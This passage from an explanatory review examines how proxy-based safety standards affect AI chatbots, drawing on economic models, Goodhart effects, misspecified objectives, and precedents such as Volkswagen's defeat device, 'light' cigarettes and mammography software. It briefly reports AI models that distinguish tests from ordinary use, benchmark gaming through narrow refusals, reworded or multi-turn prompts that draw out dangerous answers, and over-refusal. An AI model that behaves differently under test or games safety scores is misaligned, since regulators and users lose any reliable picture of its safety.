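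In all these models, quality is a single thing that buyers want more of. A minimum accuracy standard for a medical chatbot would fit that description, but a minimum standard for refusing forbidden questions fits it poorly, because most customers never ask such questions and gain little from the refusals. Ronnen notes that benefits to people other than the buyer strengthen the case for a minimum standard, as with safety products. A refusal standard could therefore benefit society and still leave the chatbot's users worse off.

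### When two firms share the work

One company (the developer) often builds a general model, and another (the specialist) adapts it for a particular use, such as screening patients. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this arrangement as a game. A regulator announces minimum safety levels for the developer, the specialist or both. The two firms agree how to split the revenue, the developer invests in the model, and the specialist then builds on it. Either firm may withdraw if it can't make a profit, and then neither earns anything.

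In the simplest version, safety is the product's only attribute, and customers pay for it. Suppose revenue is 4 per unit of final safety and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. In the full game the firms bargain over how to split revenue, but here the split is fixed at one half, so each firm receives 2 per unit. Adding *x* costs *x*², which makes the marginal cost 2*x*, so each firm stops at *x* = 1. Final safety is 2, and each firm makes a profit of 3.

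If the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 1.9, final safety falls from 2 to 1.9, because the developer now earns more by investing nothing. The specialist would have added only 1 by choice, but it must now add 1.9 to meet the floor. It complies because its revenue of 3.80 still exceeds its cost of 3.61. The developer collects 3.80 at no cost, more than the 3 it would earn by investing as before.

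| Floors | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.4 on the specialist | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.9 on the specialist | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.80 | 0.19 |
| 2.5 on the specialist | 0.26 | 2.24 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| 2 on the developer, 4 on the specialist | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With these numbers, every floor on the specialist between 1.5 and 2 reduces safety. Below 1.5 the developer would rather keep investing, and above 2 the floor is higher than the level of safety before the floor was set. Laufer and colleagues prove that with quadratic costs such a range exists whenever both firms get part of the revenue. The range is narrower when the specialist gets a larger share. In their example the firms bargain over the split, and a floor of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49 while the developer's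 share of revenue rises from 50% to about 88%.

Floors on both firms work much better, as the last row shows. Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half the revenue, so both do too little. Both would gain if they each promised to do more, but neither could trust the other to keep the promise unless the law made it binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

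The regulator in this game measures safety perfectly, so the damage from a weak floor doesn't come from a faulty proxy. The damage occurs only if customers pay for safety and the developer already invests in it. If customers paid nothing for safety, the developer would make no voluntary effort for the floor to displace. A real developer may have reasons to keep investing that the game leaves out, such as selling the model directly to the public under its own name.

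Laufer and colleagues then added performance, which is closer to usefulness, as a second attribute that customers pay for. They solved 49,686 versions of this game by computer, varying the two floors and the revenue split. Weak floors on the specialist again reduced safety in some cases. The highest combinations of safety and performance came from games with floors on both firms. The floors that the firms themselves preferred led to better results than no regulation, but didn't reach the highest levels of safety or performance.

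A safety floor can raise performance even though, in these 49,686 games, safety and performance have separate costs, so the floor doesn't change the cost of performance. A likely reason is that a strict floor could leave the specialist with a loss, and the developer then improves performance to keep the specialist in business.

The results change when the costs of safety and performance interact. If safety work makes performance more expensive, investment in both generally falls. In that case, if only the specialist faces a safety floor, the developer works only on performance, while the specialist meets the floor and gradually stops improving performance. If safety work makes performance cheaper and both firms face floors, they exceed the safety requirement. The same distinction between substitutes and complements appears in the multitask model.

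### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economic models mostly assume that the regulator measures the right thing. Manheim and Garrabrant study what happens when it doesn't, and divide Goodhart effects into four kinds, which often occur together.

Regressional effects come from noise. If the measured score is the true quality plus a random error, choosing systems with high scores also favors those with lucky errors. When the errors vary as much as true quality does, and both follow a bell curve, about half of a high scorer's lead over the average is luck. The 300-question refusal test in GB/T 45654-2025 has this problem, because a provider that tests several versions of a chatbot may end up with a lucky one rather than a better one. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

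A relationship that holds in the normal range of scores can fail at the extremes, which is called an extremal effect. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge can withstand. AILuminate's top grade could have a similar problem. When a chatbot's violation rate is about 5%, a drop probably means the chatbot is safer, but near 0.1% a drop may mostly mean that the marking software made fewer mistakes.

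A causal effect occurs when the regulator's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, if a planner places windmills where a model predicts strong wind, enough of them will slow the wind down. AILuminate's rule about medical and legal advice is a plausible case. Careful advisers tend to add disclaimers, so without a rule, a disclaimer is some evidence of care. Once a benchmark requires one, careless systems add it too, and it is no longer evidence of care.

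The fourth kind, the adversarial effect, requires someone with their own goals. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a doubtful story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Under GB/T 45654-2025, a provider may compile its own question bank on the subjects the standard sets. It could fill the bank with phrasings that its model already refuses, which would raise the score without changing the model.

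Each problem needs a different remedy. Adding questions reduces noise in the score but doesn't stop a provider from choosing easy ones. Keeping the question bank secret prevents that but doesn't address empty disclaimers. All four effects weaken the link between the score and safety, but that alone doesn't make a system less useful. Providers make a system less useful when that is the easiest way to raise its score.

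### Attributes left out of the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a machine whose goal mentions only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. People always prefer more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. The machine improves its score on the goal for as long as it can.

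If an AI system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could score better by shifting some resources from an omitted attribute to a measured one.

Their main theorem shows that this is disastrous if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Total value then eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes the goal includes. This happens because the machine can improve on the best score among acceptable states by taking from the omitted attribute, so the highest scores must belong to unacceptable states.

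"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its theorem about incomplete goals with a content recommendation system. The system's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in its goal. As the system optimizes that goal, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls steeply. The same decline occurs whichever two attributes the designers include.

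An illustrative example, not taken from the research, compares this with a floor. A developer divides a budget of 12 among measured safety *a*, usefulness that customers can see *b*, and reliability that nobody measures *c*. The total value to users is √*a* + √*b* + √*c*, so an extra unit of any attribute adds more value when there is less of it.

| What the developer does | *a* | *b* | *c* | Total value |
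|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the budget evenly | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 |
| Meets a floor of *a* ≥ 5 and splits the rest | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.98 |
| Meets a floor of *a* ≥ 9 and splits the rest | 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.45 |
| Maximises √*a* + √*b* only | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 |

The first floor causes almost no loss to users because the last unit of each attribute was worth about the same. The second floor is five times as far above the even split and causes about 25 times the loss. Maximising the two visible attributes harms users more than either floor because reliability falls to zero, even though it involves less measured safety than the second floor.

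The loss of value from the mild floor is small only if the developer divides the rest of the budget as users would want. Suppose the developer spends nothing on reliability because customers can't see it. Under the floor of 5, it spends the remaining 7 on visible usefulness, and total value is 4.88. Without a floor, it would spend all 12 on visible usefulness, for a value of 3.46, so in this case the floor makes users better off. A study that found poor reliability after a standard took effect would need to establish how poor it was before.

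The loss in the illustration is also limited, because reliability can't fall below zero, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem an omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh every gain. A limited loss seems more realistic for a commercial chatbot, because customers leave once the product becomes bad enough.

One proposed remedy is to require the machine to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that every gain in its score is a real gain. In the illustration, fixing *c* at 4 while maximising the other two attributes gives the full 6.00. The limit on false refusals in a two-sided standard protects one attribute in this way, but only as well as the test measures that attribute.

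Another remedy is to keep revising the goal so that it covers the attributes that matter most at the time. This works if the machine changes things slowly compared with the revisions and doesn't waste resources. The monthly updates to the question banks in GB/T 45654-2025 wouldn't count as such a revision, because they change the questions and not the attributes the test covers.

An objective can also fail by rewarding an intermediate stage on the way to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a large reward for reaching its final goal but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. Suppose the reward is 100 and the agent can collect it once every 100 steps, an average of 1 per step. If the designer also gives 5 per step for staying at an intermediate stage, the agent does best by staying there and never reaching the goal. Refusal is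 similarly a means to safety, so a training process that rewards refusals themselves could fail in this way. A threshold would carry less of this risk, since the system gets no reward for further refusals once it has passed.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a machine's badly specified goal with a contract that can't cover every situation. People who work under such contracts fill some of the gaps by considering what their community thinks is wrong. Unlike the machines in these models, a company that has to meet a legal threshold employs people who know what the rule is for, and it has to consider its customers and the courts. A training algorithm is guided only by the score, unless its designers add something else.

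### Mild floors, severe floors and maximisation

The table sets out what the models predict for users, with the assumptions that do most of the work.

| Pressure | Predicted effect on usefulness | What the prediction depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Mild floor | A small loss, none, or a gain | The developer spends what is left as users would want; for a gain, firms compete on price and buyers value the measured quality |
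| Severe floor | A loss that grows faster than the floor, and perhaps fewer suppliers | Safety and usefulness compete for the same resources |
| Maximisation | Whatever the score leaves out falls as low as it can | The omitted attribute uses resources that could raise the score, and nobody steps in |

Almost every model that predicts a loss relies on the assumption about shared resources, and whether that assumption holds can change with technology. As filters improve, a floor that is severe when a regulator introduces it may become mild within a few years unless the regulator raises it.

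Whether a standard leads developers to meet a minimum or to maximise their scores also depends on its design. The limits in GB/T 45654-2025 are fixed, so once a provider has enough margin to avoid failing by chance, it gains nothing more from the test by doing better. The cut-offs for most AILuminate grades move, which could gradually push developers to maximise their scores.

The floor models describe firms that respond to a rule and can withdraw. The record of cars and household appliances, which have faced legal floors for decades, tests these models. The maximisation models are closer to training a model against a score, and experiments with safety training test them.

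## What happened when other products were regulated by proxy

Regulators have judged cars, cigarettes, household appliances and medical software by proxy for decades, so researchers can study what happened to the products. Much of this evidence concerns firms that faced a legal threshold, but little of the evidence on AI does. The evidence on cars is the most detailed because official data cover the weight, power and fuel use of almost every model.

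### Fuel economy and horsepower

The US Congress introduced fuel economy standards in 1975 to cut the country's oil use. The proxy is the distance a car travels on a gallon of fuel in a laboratory test, averaged over the cars a company sells in a year. The original rule set no limits on weight or power, and it did not measure how far people drive.

Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, estimated how much fuel economy a maker gives up for weight and power. He used about 27,000 records of vehicles on sale between 1980 and 2006, covering nearly all the cars and light trucks (a class that includes pickups and SUVs) subject to the standards. For cars, one of his main equations is

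ln(fuel economy) = *T* − 0.42 ln(weight) − 0.26 ln(horsepower) − 0.045 ln(torque) + other features,

where *T* stands for the technology of a given year. A car that is 10% lighter goes about 4% further on a gallon, and one with 10% less horsepower goes almost 3% further. These are correlations between models, so they only approximate what a maker would gain by changing a particular car.

Vehicle technology improved so much that by 2006, vehicles with the weight and power of 1980 models could have gone nearly 60% further on a gallon. Average fuel economy rose by only 15%, because carmakers used most of the new technology to build bigger and faster cars. Over the same period, the average vehicle became 26% heavier and its horsepower rose by 107%, according to MIT.

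The economic models predict much the same for a minimum standard that stops rising. The fuel-economy standard for passenger cars rose substantially between 1978 and 1990 and then stayed flat. Knittel estimates that technology raised the fuel economy of cars of a given weight and power by about 3.7% a year between 1980 and 1985, but by only about 1.5% a year between 1990 and 2006. Petrol was expensive in the early 1980s and later became cheaper, so the standard probably explains only part of the slowdown.

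Knittel's figures show how much the loss of power needed to meet a fuel-economy standard depends on the deadline. In 2007 the US adopted a target of 35 miles per gallon by 2020, and the next administration called for 35.5 by 2016. Assuming an average rate of progress and an unchanged mix of cars and trucks, Knittel found that makers could meet the 2020 target by giving up less than a quarter of the weight and power that vehicles had gained since 1980. To meet the 2016 target, they would have to give up about half. He did not estimate what cars would have been like without a standard, so his figures don't show how much power buyers lost because of it.

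The standards also treated light trucks more leniently than cars. Trucks grew from about 20% of sales in 1980 to over 51% in 2004, so the average standard across all vehicles sold hardly changed after 1983. Many buyers may have wanted trucks anyway, but the lower standard let companies sell more of them without making them as fuel-efficient as cars.

### Weight classes in Japan

Japan's fuel economy targets fall in steps as cars get heavier, because heavy cars can't easily match the fuel economy of light ones. In a hypothetical example, cars under 1,300 kilograms must travel 16 kilometres on a litre of fuel, while cars of 1,300 kilograms or more must travel only 14. A car that weighs 1,290 kilograms and travels 15 kilometres on a litre fails. Its maker could make it pass by redesigning the engine or by adding ten kilograms of weight.

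Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for added weight by comparing the number of cars at each weight with the smooth pattern expected if the steps had no effect. A cluster of cars just past a step suggests that makers added weight to reach it. Ito and Sallee estimated that makers had added an average of 110 kilograms to 10% of Japanese vehicles in response to the rule. The version published in 2018 also reports that vehicle weight increased in response to the regulation.

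The extra weight worked against the rule's goal, because heavier cars use more fuel. If Knittel's estimate for American cars holds in Japan, adding 110 kilograms to a 1,100-kilogram car cuts its fuel economy by about 4%. Heavier cars are also more dangerous to everyone outside them, a danger the rule didn't measure and buyers had little reason to consider. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate the harm from this added danger at $1 billion a year, based on the link between vehicle weight and deaths and the dollar value economists place on a life.

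Ito and Sallee still see a case for weight-based targets, because a single target for all cars makes each improvement much more expensive for makers of heavy cars than for makers of light ones. They estimated the costs of changing weight and fuel economy from how companies redesigned cars to qualify for a 2009 subsidy, then simulated different rules. When companies could not trade, weight-based targets did better than a single target, despite the added weight. If companies that beat a single target could sell the surplus to those that missed it, weight-based targets were only an imperfect substitute. An AI rule with looser requirements for small developers would similarly encourage those near the size cutoff to stay below it, though it might still be fairer than the same requirements for everyone.

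### Test results and road results in Europe

Before 2007, a European car's official fuel consumption served mainly to inform buyers. The European Union then announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each company's new cars, which it calculates from fuel consumption, and several countries began to base car taxes on the same figure. The figure came from a laboratory test in which a professional driver followed a fixed series of speeds with the car on rollers.

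Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the test figures with the fuel that cars used on the road. A Dutch fuel-card company gave them records of drivers who typed in their odometer reading whenever they filled up. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million visits to the pump by 266,000 drivers. For each type of vehicle they calculated

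gap = (road consumption − test consumption) / test consumption.

The gap between official and on-road fuel consumption was around 12% for cars released in the late 1990s and almost 55% for those released in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, while on-road consumption fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65% of the improvement measured since the policy began was false.

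Carmakers could improve a test result in many ways without improving the car. They paid the test facilities, and the procedure left testers much freedom. Testers taped over the seams of the bodywork, took off the side mirrors and over-inflated the tyres. A company could also tune an engine to the exact series of speeds in the test.

The rule reached all the makers at about the same time, so Reynaert and Sallee had no unregulated group for comparison and relied partly on timing. But the gap grew at all ten brands with the most data. It also grew by about 41 percentage points after they adjusted for the model, the season and the distance driven, and by 34 when they also adjusted for the car's age. Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, which could explain a large gap but not a growing one, unless their habits also changed.

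Buyers lost reliable information and chose cars that cost more to run than the label suggested. However, gaming the test also saved companies the cost of real compliance, and they passed on some of the saving in lower prices. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations of the European market, the benefit from lower prices was roughly ten times the loss from bad information, so buyers were better off overall even when they fully believed the ratings. Buyers lost substantially when the simulated companies complied honestly. The simulations probably exaggerate that loss, because companies could comply only by selling more of their efficient models, not by improving any car. Reynaert and Sallee reached the same conclusion about buyers in the version they published in 2021.

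A company that can fake the proxy has less need to make its product worse. Its customers keep a product they like, while other people bear the harm the rule should have prevented. Reynaert and Sallee value the missing emission cuts at $1.2 billion a year across Europe between 2010 and 2014. Similarly, a developer that trains a chatbot to refuse only close copies of the test questions may leave it as useful as before and hardly any safer, so evidence that users lost nothing doesn't show that a standard worked.

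### Volkswagen's defeat device

The US uses laboratory tests to enforce its limits on cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage health. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected the test and turned the emission controls on fully only while it lasted. In ordinary driving, the cars with smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, and those with larger engines up to nine times.

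Researchers who analysed Volkswagen's software traced the temptation to cheat to a trade-off in diesel engines. The engine's computer must sometimes sacrifice performance or efficiency to keep emissions down, according to UC San Diego, where some of the researchers worked. Drivers notice performance and efficiency but can't see nitrogen oxides. The software let Volkswagen preserve what its customers were paying for and still pass the emissions test.

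The official test could not have exposed the fraud, because the cars met the emissions limits during it. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, found high emissions from cars in use, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. In September 2015, a week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening for such software. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. Some AI models can also tell a test from ordinary use, even if nobody programmed them to.

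### Crash tests on the driver's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. Like AILuminate's grades, the ratings are not legally required, but carmakers advertise good ones. In 2012 the institute introduced a "small overlap" test, in which the outer quarter of the car's front on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The goal is to prevent deaths and injuries, and the proxy combines damage to the driver's compartment with the forces on a dummy.

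Carmakers responded quickly to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's small overlap crash test, but mainly on the driver's side, which was the side tested. In 2016 the institute ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had its top rating, Good, for protecting the driver. Only one would have earned Good for protecting the passenger, and another, the Toyota RAV4, would have received Poor, the lowest rating. The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017.

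These results don't suggest that passengers were worse off than before 2012. The institute had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that helped them improve more cars sooner. This was sensible, since many cars carry a driver but no front passenger. But until the institute tested the passenger side, carmakers had much less reason to improve it.

Data on road deaths suggest that the protection these tests measure is real. In an earlier study of its side-impact test, the institute's researchers found that drivers of cars rated Good were about 70% less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars rated Poor, after accounting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. In a similar comparison for the institute's older frontal test, the risk of death in frontal crashes was 46% lower. Highly rated cars may also have other safety features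 that explain part of these differences.

### Tar and the smoking machine

In 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission began measuring the tar in cigarette smoke with a machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff every minute. The American figures were meant to inform smokers, while the European Union set a legal limit on the same kind of measurement to reduce disease. The limit was 15 milligrams of tar per cigarette from the end of 1992, then 12, and 10 from 2004.

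Cigarette makers lowered the reading partly by making tiny holes in the filter. When the testing machine puffed, it drew in air through the holes, which diluted the smoke. Smokers covered some of the holes with their lips or fingers. They also took larger or more frequent puffs to get the amount of nicotine they wanted from a weaker cigarette.

*Smokers of Low-Yield Cigarettes Do Not Consume Less Nicotine* (Benowitz et al., 1983) measured a by-product of nicotine in the blood of 272 smokers and found that its level had almost no relation to the machine's figures for their brands. *Cigarette Tar Yields in Relation to Mortality from Lung Cancer* (Harris et al., 2004) followed more than 900,000 American adults for six years and found that smokers of low-tar and very-low-tar cigarettes died of lung cancer as often as smokers of medium-tar filter cigarettes. Only smokers of unfiltered cigarettes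 with the highest tar had a greater risk. The machine's tar figure therefore tracked lung cancer risk at the top of the range, but not in the range where makers competed to sell "light" brands.

Smokers still got the nicotine they were buying, but they no longer had accurate information about the danger, and some probably switched to a "light" brand instead of quitting. The Federal Trade Commission withdrew its support for the test method in 2008, and a US ban on describing cigarettes as "light" took effect in 2010.

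### Household appliances

Energy standards for household appliances limit how much energy an appliance may use in a standard test, with the goal of reducing energy use at home. Makers could also have met these standards by selling worse products, such as smaller, slower or more expensive machines, but studies of US sales find little sign that they did.

In *Do energy efficiency standards hurt consumers?*, Brucal and Roberts studied appliance sales between 2001 and 2011, when standards changed for some appliances but not others. Average prices would have been misleading, because a standard that removes the cheapest models raises the average even if no remaining model costs more. They therefore built a price index from price changes within each model and from how buyers moved between old and new models. Prices fell, while quality and the benefit to buyers rose, especially when standards became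 stricter.

According to an earlier version of the study, the energy-saving features of washing machines improved, and so did features outside the standard that save space and make the machines more convenient. In a working paper, Brucal and Roberts conclude more cautiously that the standards had at worst a negligible effect on buyers and at best gave them lower prices and better washers and refrigerators.

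Ronnen's model predicts that a standard benefits buyers by strengthening competition between firms. Brucal and Roberts found the benefit but little sign of stronger competition. Much of the fall in prices came from makers cutting the prices of older models that were losing sales to their own new ones. A standard that forces a maker to redesign a machine may lead it to make other improvements at the same time. In the terms of the multitask model, efficiency and convenience would then be complements.

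Houde and Spurlock (2015), in *Do Energy Efficiency Standards Improve Quality?*, inferred appliance quality from the models people chose at given prices. They found that several stricter standards raised quality, including aspects unrelated to energy, with only modest effects on price. In *Minimum Energy Efficiency Standards and Appliances*, they suggest that standards might help because manufacturers may hold quality back when they have market power, and may also invest too little in new designs.

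This evidence has some weaknesses. In the earlier version of Brucal and Roberts's study, older dryers also lost sales and value to newer ones from the same maker, although no new dryer standard took effect in those years. The washer standard might have prompted new dryers, since shops often sell the two in pairs, but makers might also have been redesigning both anyway. Methods based on what people buy also miss faults that appear only after years of use. Both pairs of researchers had funding for this work from the US Department of Energy, which sets the standards, or from a laboratory it funds. The studies show that buyers did well, but they don't show how much energy households saved.

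### Software that reads mammograms

The closest precedent in software is computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system in 1998, largely on evidence that it marked most known cancers on stored films, including many that radiologists had missed. Its success at marking cancers was a proxy for the goal of finding more cancers early. By 2008, clinics used computer-aided detection for about three-quarters of screening mammograms in Medicare, the US health programme for older people.

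Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied the software in ordinary practice, using records of 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics in three US states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics adopted the software during that time, so the researchers could compare those seven before and after adoption, and also compare them with the clinics that never adopted it.

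| In the seven clinics | Before the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer whom radiologists wrongly called back | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Cancers present that radiologists detected | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Both improvements in detecting cancer could have been due to chance, but the increase in false alarms was too large for that. Radiologists called back about 30 more of every 1,000 healthy women, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth.

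Only about five in 1,000 of the women had cancer, so nearly all the marks fell on healthy tissue. The software was approved on evidence that it could find cancers, but that evidence could not predict how radiologists would respond to hundreds of false marks for every real one. They seem to have become more willing to call women back for further tests. This resembles the effect of lowering a safety filter's cut-off.

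Fenton and colleagues observed the early years of the software, when clinics used film and radiologists were still learning to use it. Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. The software no longer led to more false alarms, since radiologists correctly cleared 91.6% of healthy women with it and 91.4% without it. But it still did not help them find more cancers. They detected 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, detection was significantly worse with the software, possibly because some of them relied on it to catch what they missed.

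Together, the two studies suggest that users can adapt to a tool's false alarms, but that adapting doesn't produce the benefit the proxy was meant to ensure.

### When a proxy standard did harm

These cases differ in what the test left out and in who could see it.

| Case | What the test left out | Could buyers see it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fuel economy | Weight and power | Yes | Both grew, and the average standard stalled |
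| Japanese weight classes | Danger to people outside the car | They had little reason to look | Makers made 10% of vehicles heavier |
| European fuel ratings | Fuel use on the road | Not before buying | Ratings improved much more than cars did |
| Volkswagen | Emissions on the road | No | Up to 40 times the permitted emissions |
| Crash tests | The passenger's side | No | Drivers gained protection and passengers waited for it |
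| Cigarettes | How people smoke | They noticed nicotine but not tar | Little or no benefit to health |
| Appliances | Price, size and convenience | Yes | Prices fell and quality rose |
| Mammography software | How radiologists respond | Patients could not | More false alarms at first, and no clear gain in detection |

Whether a useful quality survives regulation by proxy seems to depend most on whether buyers can see it. Makers protected horsepower, nicotine and the convenience of washing machines because customers would have noticed their loss. The qualities that suffered or lagged were mostly ones that the test didn't measure and customers couldn't see. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about attributes left out of a goal, except that a company also has to satisfy its customers. If AI follows the same pattern, a developer under a safety standard would probably take more care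 over refusals than over small losses of accuracy.

Makers can distort a predictable test, but whether they do depends on whether changing the result costs less than changing the product. Companies knew the appliance and crash tests in advance, and those tests still did more good than harm. In Europe, carmakers could change the result at little cost by using tape and pumping up the tyres. Reynaert and Sallee note that American law specifies the test vehicle and procedure much more explicitly, which makes such tricks harder. Volkswagen still cheated there, presumably because writing software cost less than cleaning the exhaust.

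The gap between the proxy and the goal did the most damage where people changed their behavior in response to the product. This was less of a problem in crash tests, because a dummy sits in a car much as a driver does. But smoking machines didn't reproduce how smokers draw harder on low-nicotine cigarettes to satisfy a craving, and tests of mammography software on stored films didn't show how radiologists would respond to its marks after dismissing dozens of false ones. AI systems probably resemble cigarettes and mammography software more than cars, because people reword refused requests and come to rely on answers that are usually right.

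Eight examples are too few to show how much each of these conditions matters. Standards that worked are also probably under-represented, because researchers tend to study a standard after somebody suspects a problem.

### Whether AI benchmarks resemble crash tests

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that AI benchmarks do not work like crash tests, though regulators want them to. Engineers have a physical theory of how a few causes, such as speed and the car's construction, determine the result of a collision. They can expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 kilometres per hour to withstand a slower one. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model arrives at an answer, so a good score on the tested questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to a slightly different one.

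Their experiment used 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. They gave each request to 11 models in 20 versions that kept its meaning but changed the formatting or the instructions around it, and had another model judge the 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20%. In some cases a model refused one version but gave dangerous instructions in response to another that differed only in capital letters, punctuation and a few words.

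A variation of 5% is large for a rule with a 95% threshold, because a provider could pass or fail depending on how the assessor typed the questions. An assessor could reduce this problem by averaging over many versions of the questions, but the average would still hide any single version that gets a dangerous answer. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so the results of the most capable systems may vary less.

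The record of other products supports the argument only in part, because understanding how a car works isn't enough to predict how its maker will respond to a test. Physical theory lets an engineer reason from one crash speed to another, but it didn't show that makers had strengthened one side of the car. The institute had to crash the other side to find out. Engineers understand fuel consumption and diesel exhaust at least as well as they understand collisions, yet the tests of both badly misled regulators.

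Evidence as well as theory supports crash tests, since counts of road deaths show that highly rated cars save lives. A regulator could check an AI benchmark in the same way, by comparing models' scores with the harm they do in use, without understanding how the models work internally. Doctors have long used drugs that work in trials even though nobody fully understands why. Such checks are harder for AI than for cars, however, because developers often replace a model within months, serious harm is probably rare, and no official body counts it as the police count road deaths.

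Stanovsky and colleagues would drop benchmarks as a basis for approval. They propose human oversight and audits of what the system does in the real world for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, and warnings and disclaimers for everything else. The mammography studies are a reason for caution about human oversight, because a radiologist checked every image and still did no better with the software than without it. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise this danger and call for research on how to keep experts from approving a system's output without scrutiny.

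Their proposal for audits has more support. Researchers discovered the false fuel ratings in a fuel-card company's records, and they discovered Volkswagen's software by measuring cars in use. They learned from smokers' blood tests and death records that "light" cigarettes were no safer, and from the files of ordinary clinics that the mammography software didn't help.

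## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

When a safety standard makes a chatbot less useful, the loss is hard to justify unless the standard's proxy tracks safety. For crash tests and cigarettes, death records eventually showed whether the proxies tracked safety. AI has no comparable records, so researchers have to audit safety benchmarks less directly.

These audits concern construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. A valid test of honesty should agree with other tests of honesty and should not mainly measure something else, such as vocabulary. Many of the safety benchmarks that researchers have checked do poorly on at least one of these criteria.

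### A review of 210 benchmarks

In the broadest audit, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks. They searched the titles and abstracts of conference papers and preprints for "benchmark" combined with words such as safety, bias or privacy. They read the papers in batches and recorded each benchmark's definition of risk, scoring method and justification for its score. After 160 benchmarks they stopped finding new kinds of problem, and they continued to 210 to check.

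Only 79 of the benchmarks, or 38%, ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Grounding shows whose idea of harm a benchmark uses, but it doesn't make the score reliable. AIR-Bench takes its categories from regulations and company policies, yet Stanovsky and colleagues found that its scores changed when they reformatted the questions.

Most of the benchmarks (143, or 68%) rely on single-turn exchanges, in which the model gets one message and gives one answer. Real conversations are often longer. Someone with bad intentions can lead a chatbot step by step to something it would refuse if asked outright, and a nurse can explain in her second message why she needs to know about an overdose. A single-turn test misses both cases, so it could overstate both how safe a system is and how often it fails legitimate users.

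Most of the benchmarks (79%) mainly report a pass rate, which counts a mild insult and a bomb recipe as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

A pass rate also doesn't account for how often people make each kind of request. On AIR-Bench, Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 81% of requests for sexual content and 85% of those involving violence or extremism. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content accounted for 5.9% of requests and violence or extremism for only 0.8%. Yu and colleagues multiply each failure rate by how common the request is. They estimate that, in every 10,000 requests, the model would answer about 115 for sexual content and 12 involving violence or extremism. The estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test requests,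 and it counts answers rather than harm. It still shows that a model with similar scores in two categories can answer far more requests in one than in the other.

Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as indicators of trends. Their definition of safety also includes fairness and privacy, so the percentages may differ for the narrower tests a regulator would choose.

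### A proxy of a proxy

Yu and colleagues' most serious criticism is that safety benchmarks have a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. One of their examples comes from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. A doctor mentions two patients, one slim and one obese, and the question is which of them has had healthy habits recently. The story doesn't include that information, so an unbiased model should answer that it can't tell.

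The harm to prevent is that a prejudiced system will treat obese people worse. Nobody can observe that before release, so BBQ instead tests whether the model infers a person's habits from their weight. It records the model's behaviour only as a choice of A, B or C, and the score is the share of correct choices. A standard built on BBQ would add a pass mark, and a buyer would see only that the system had passed a bias test.

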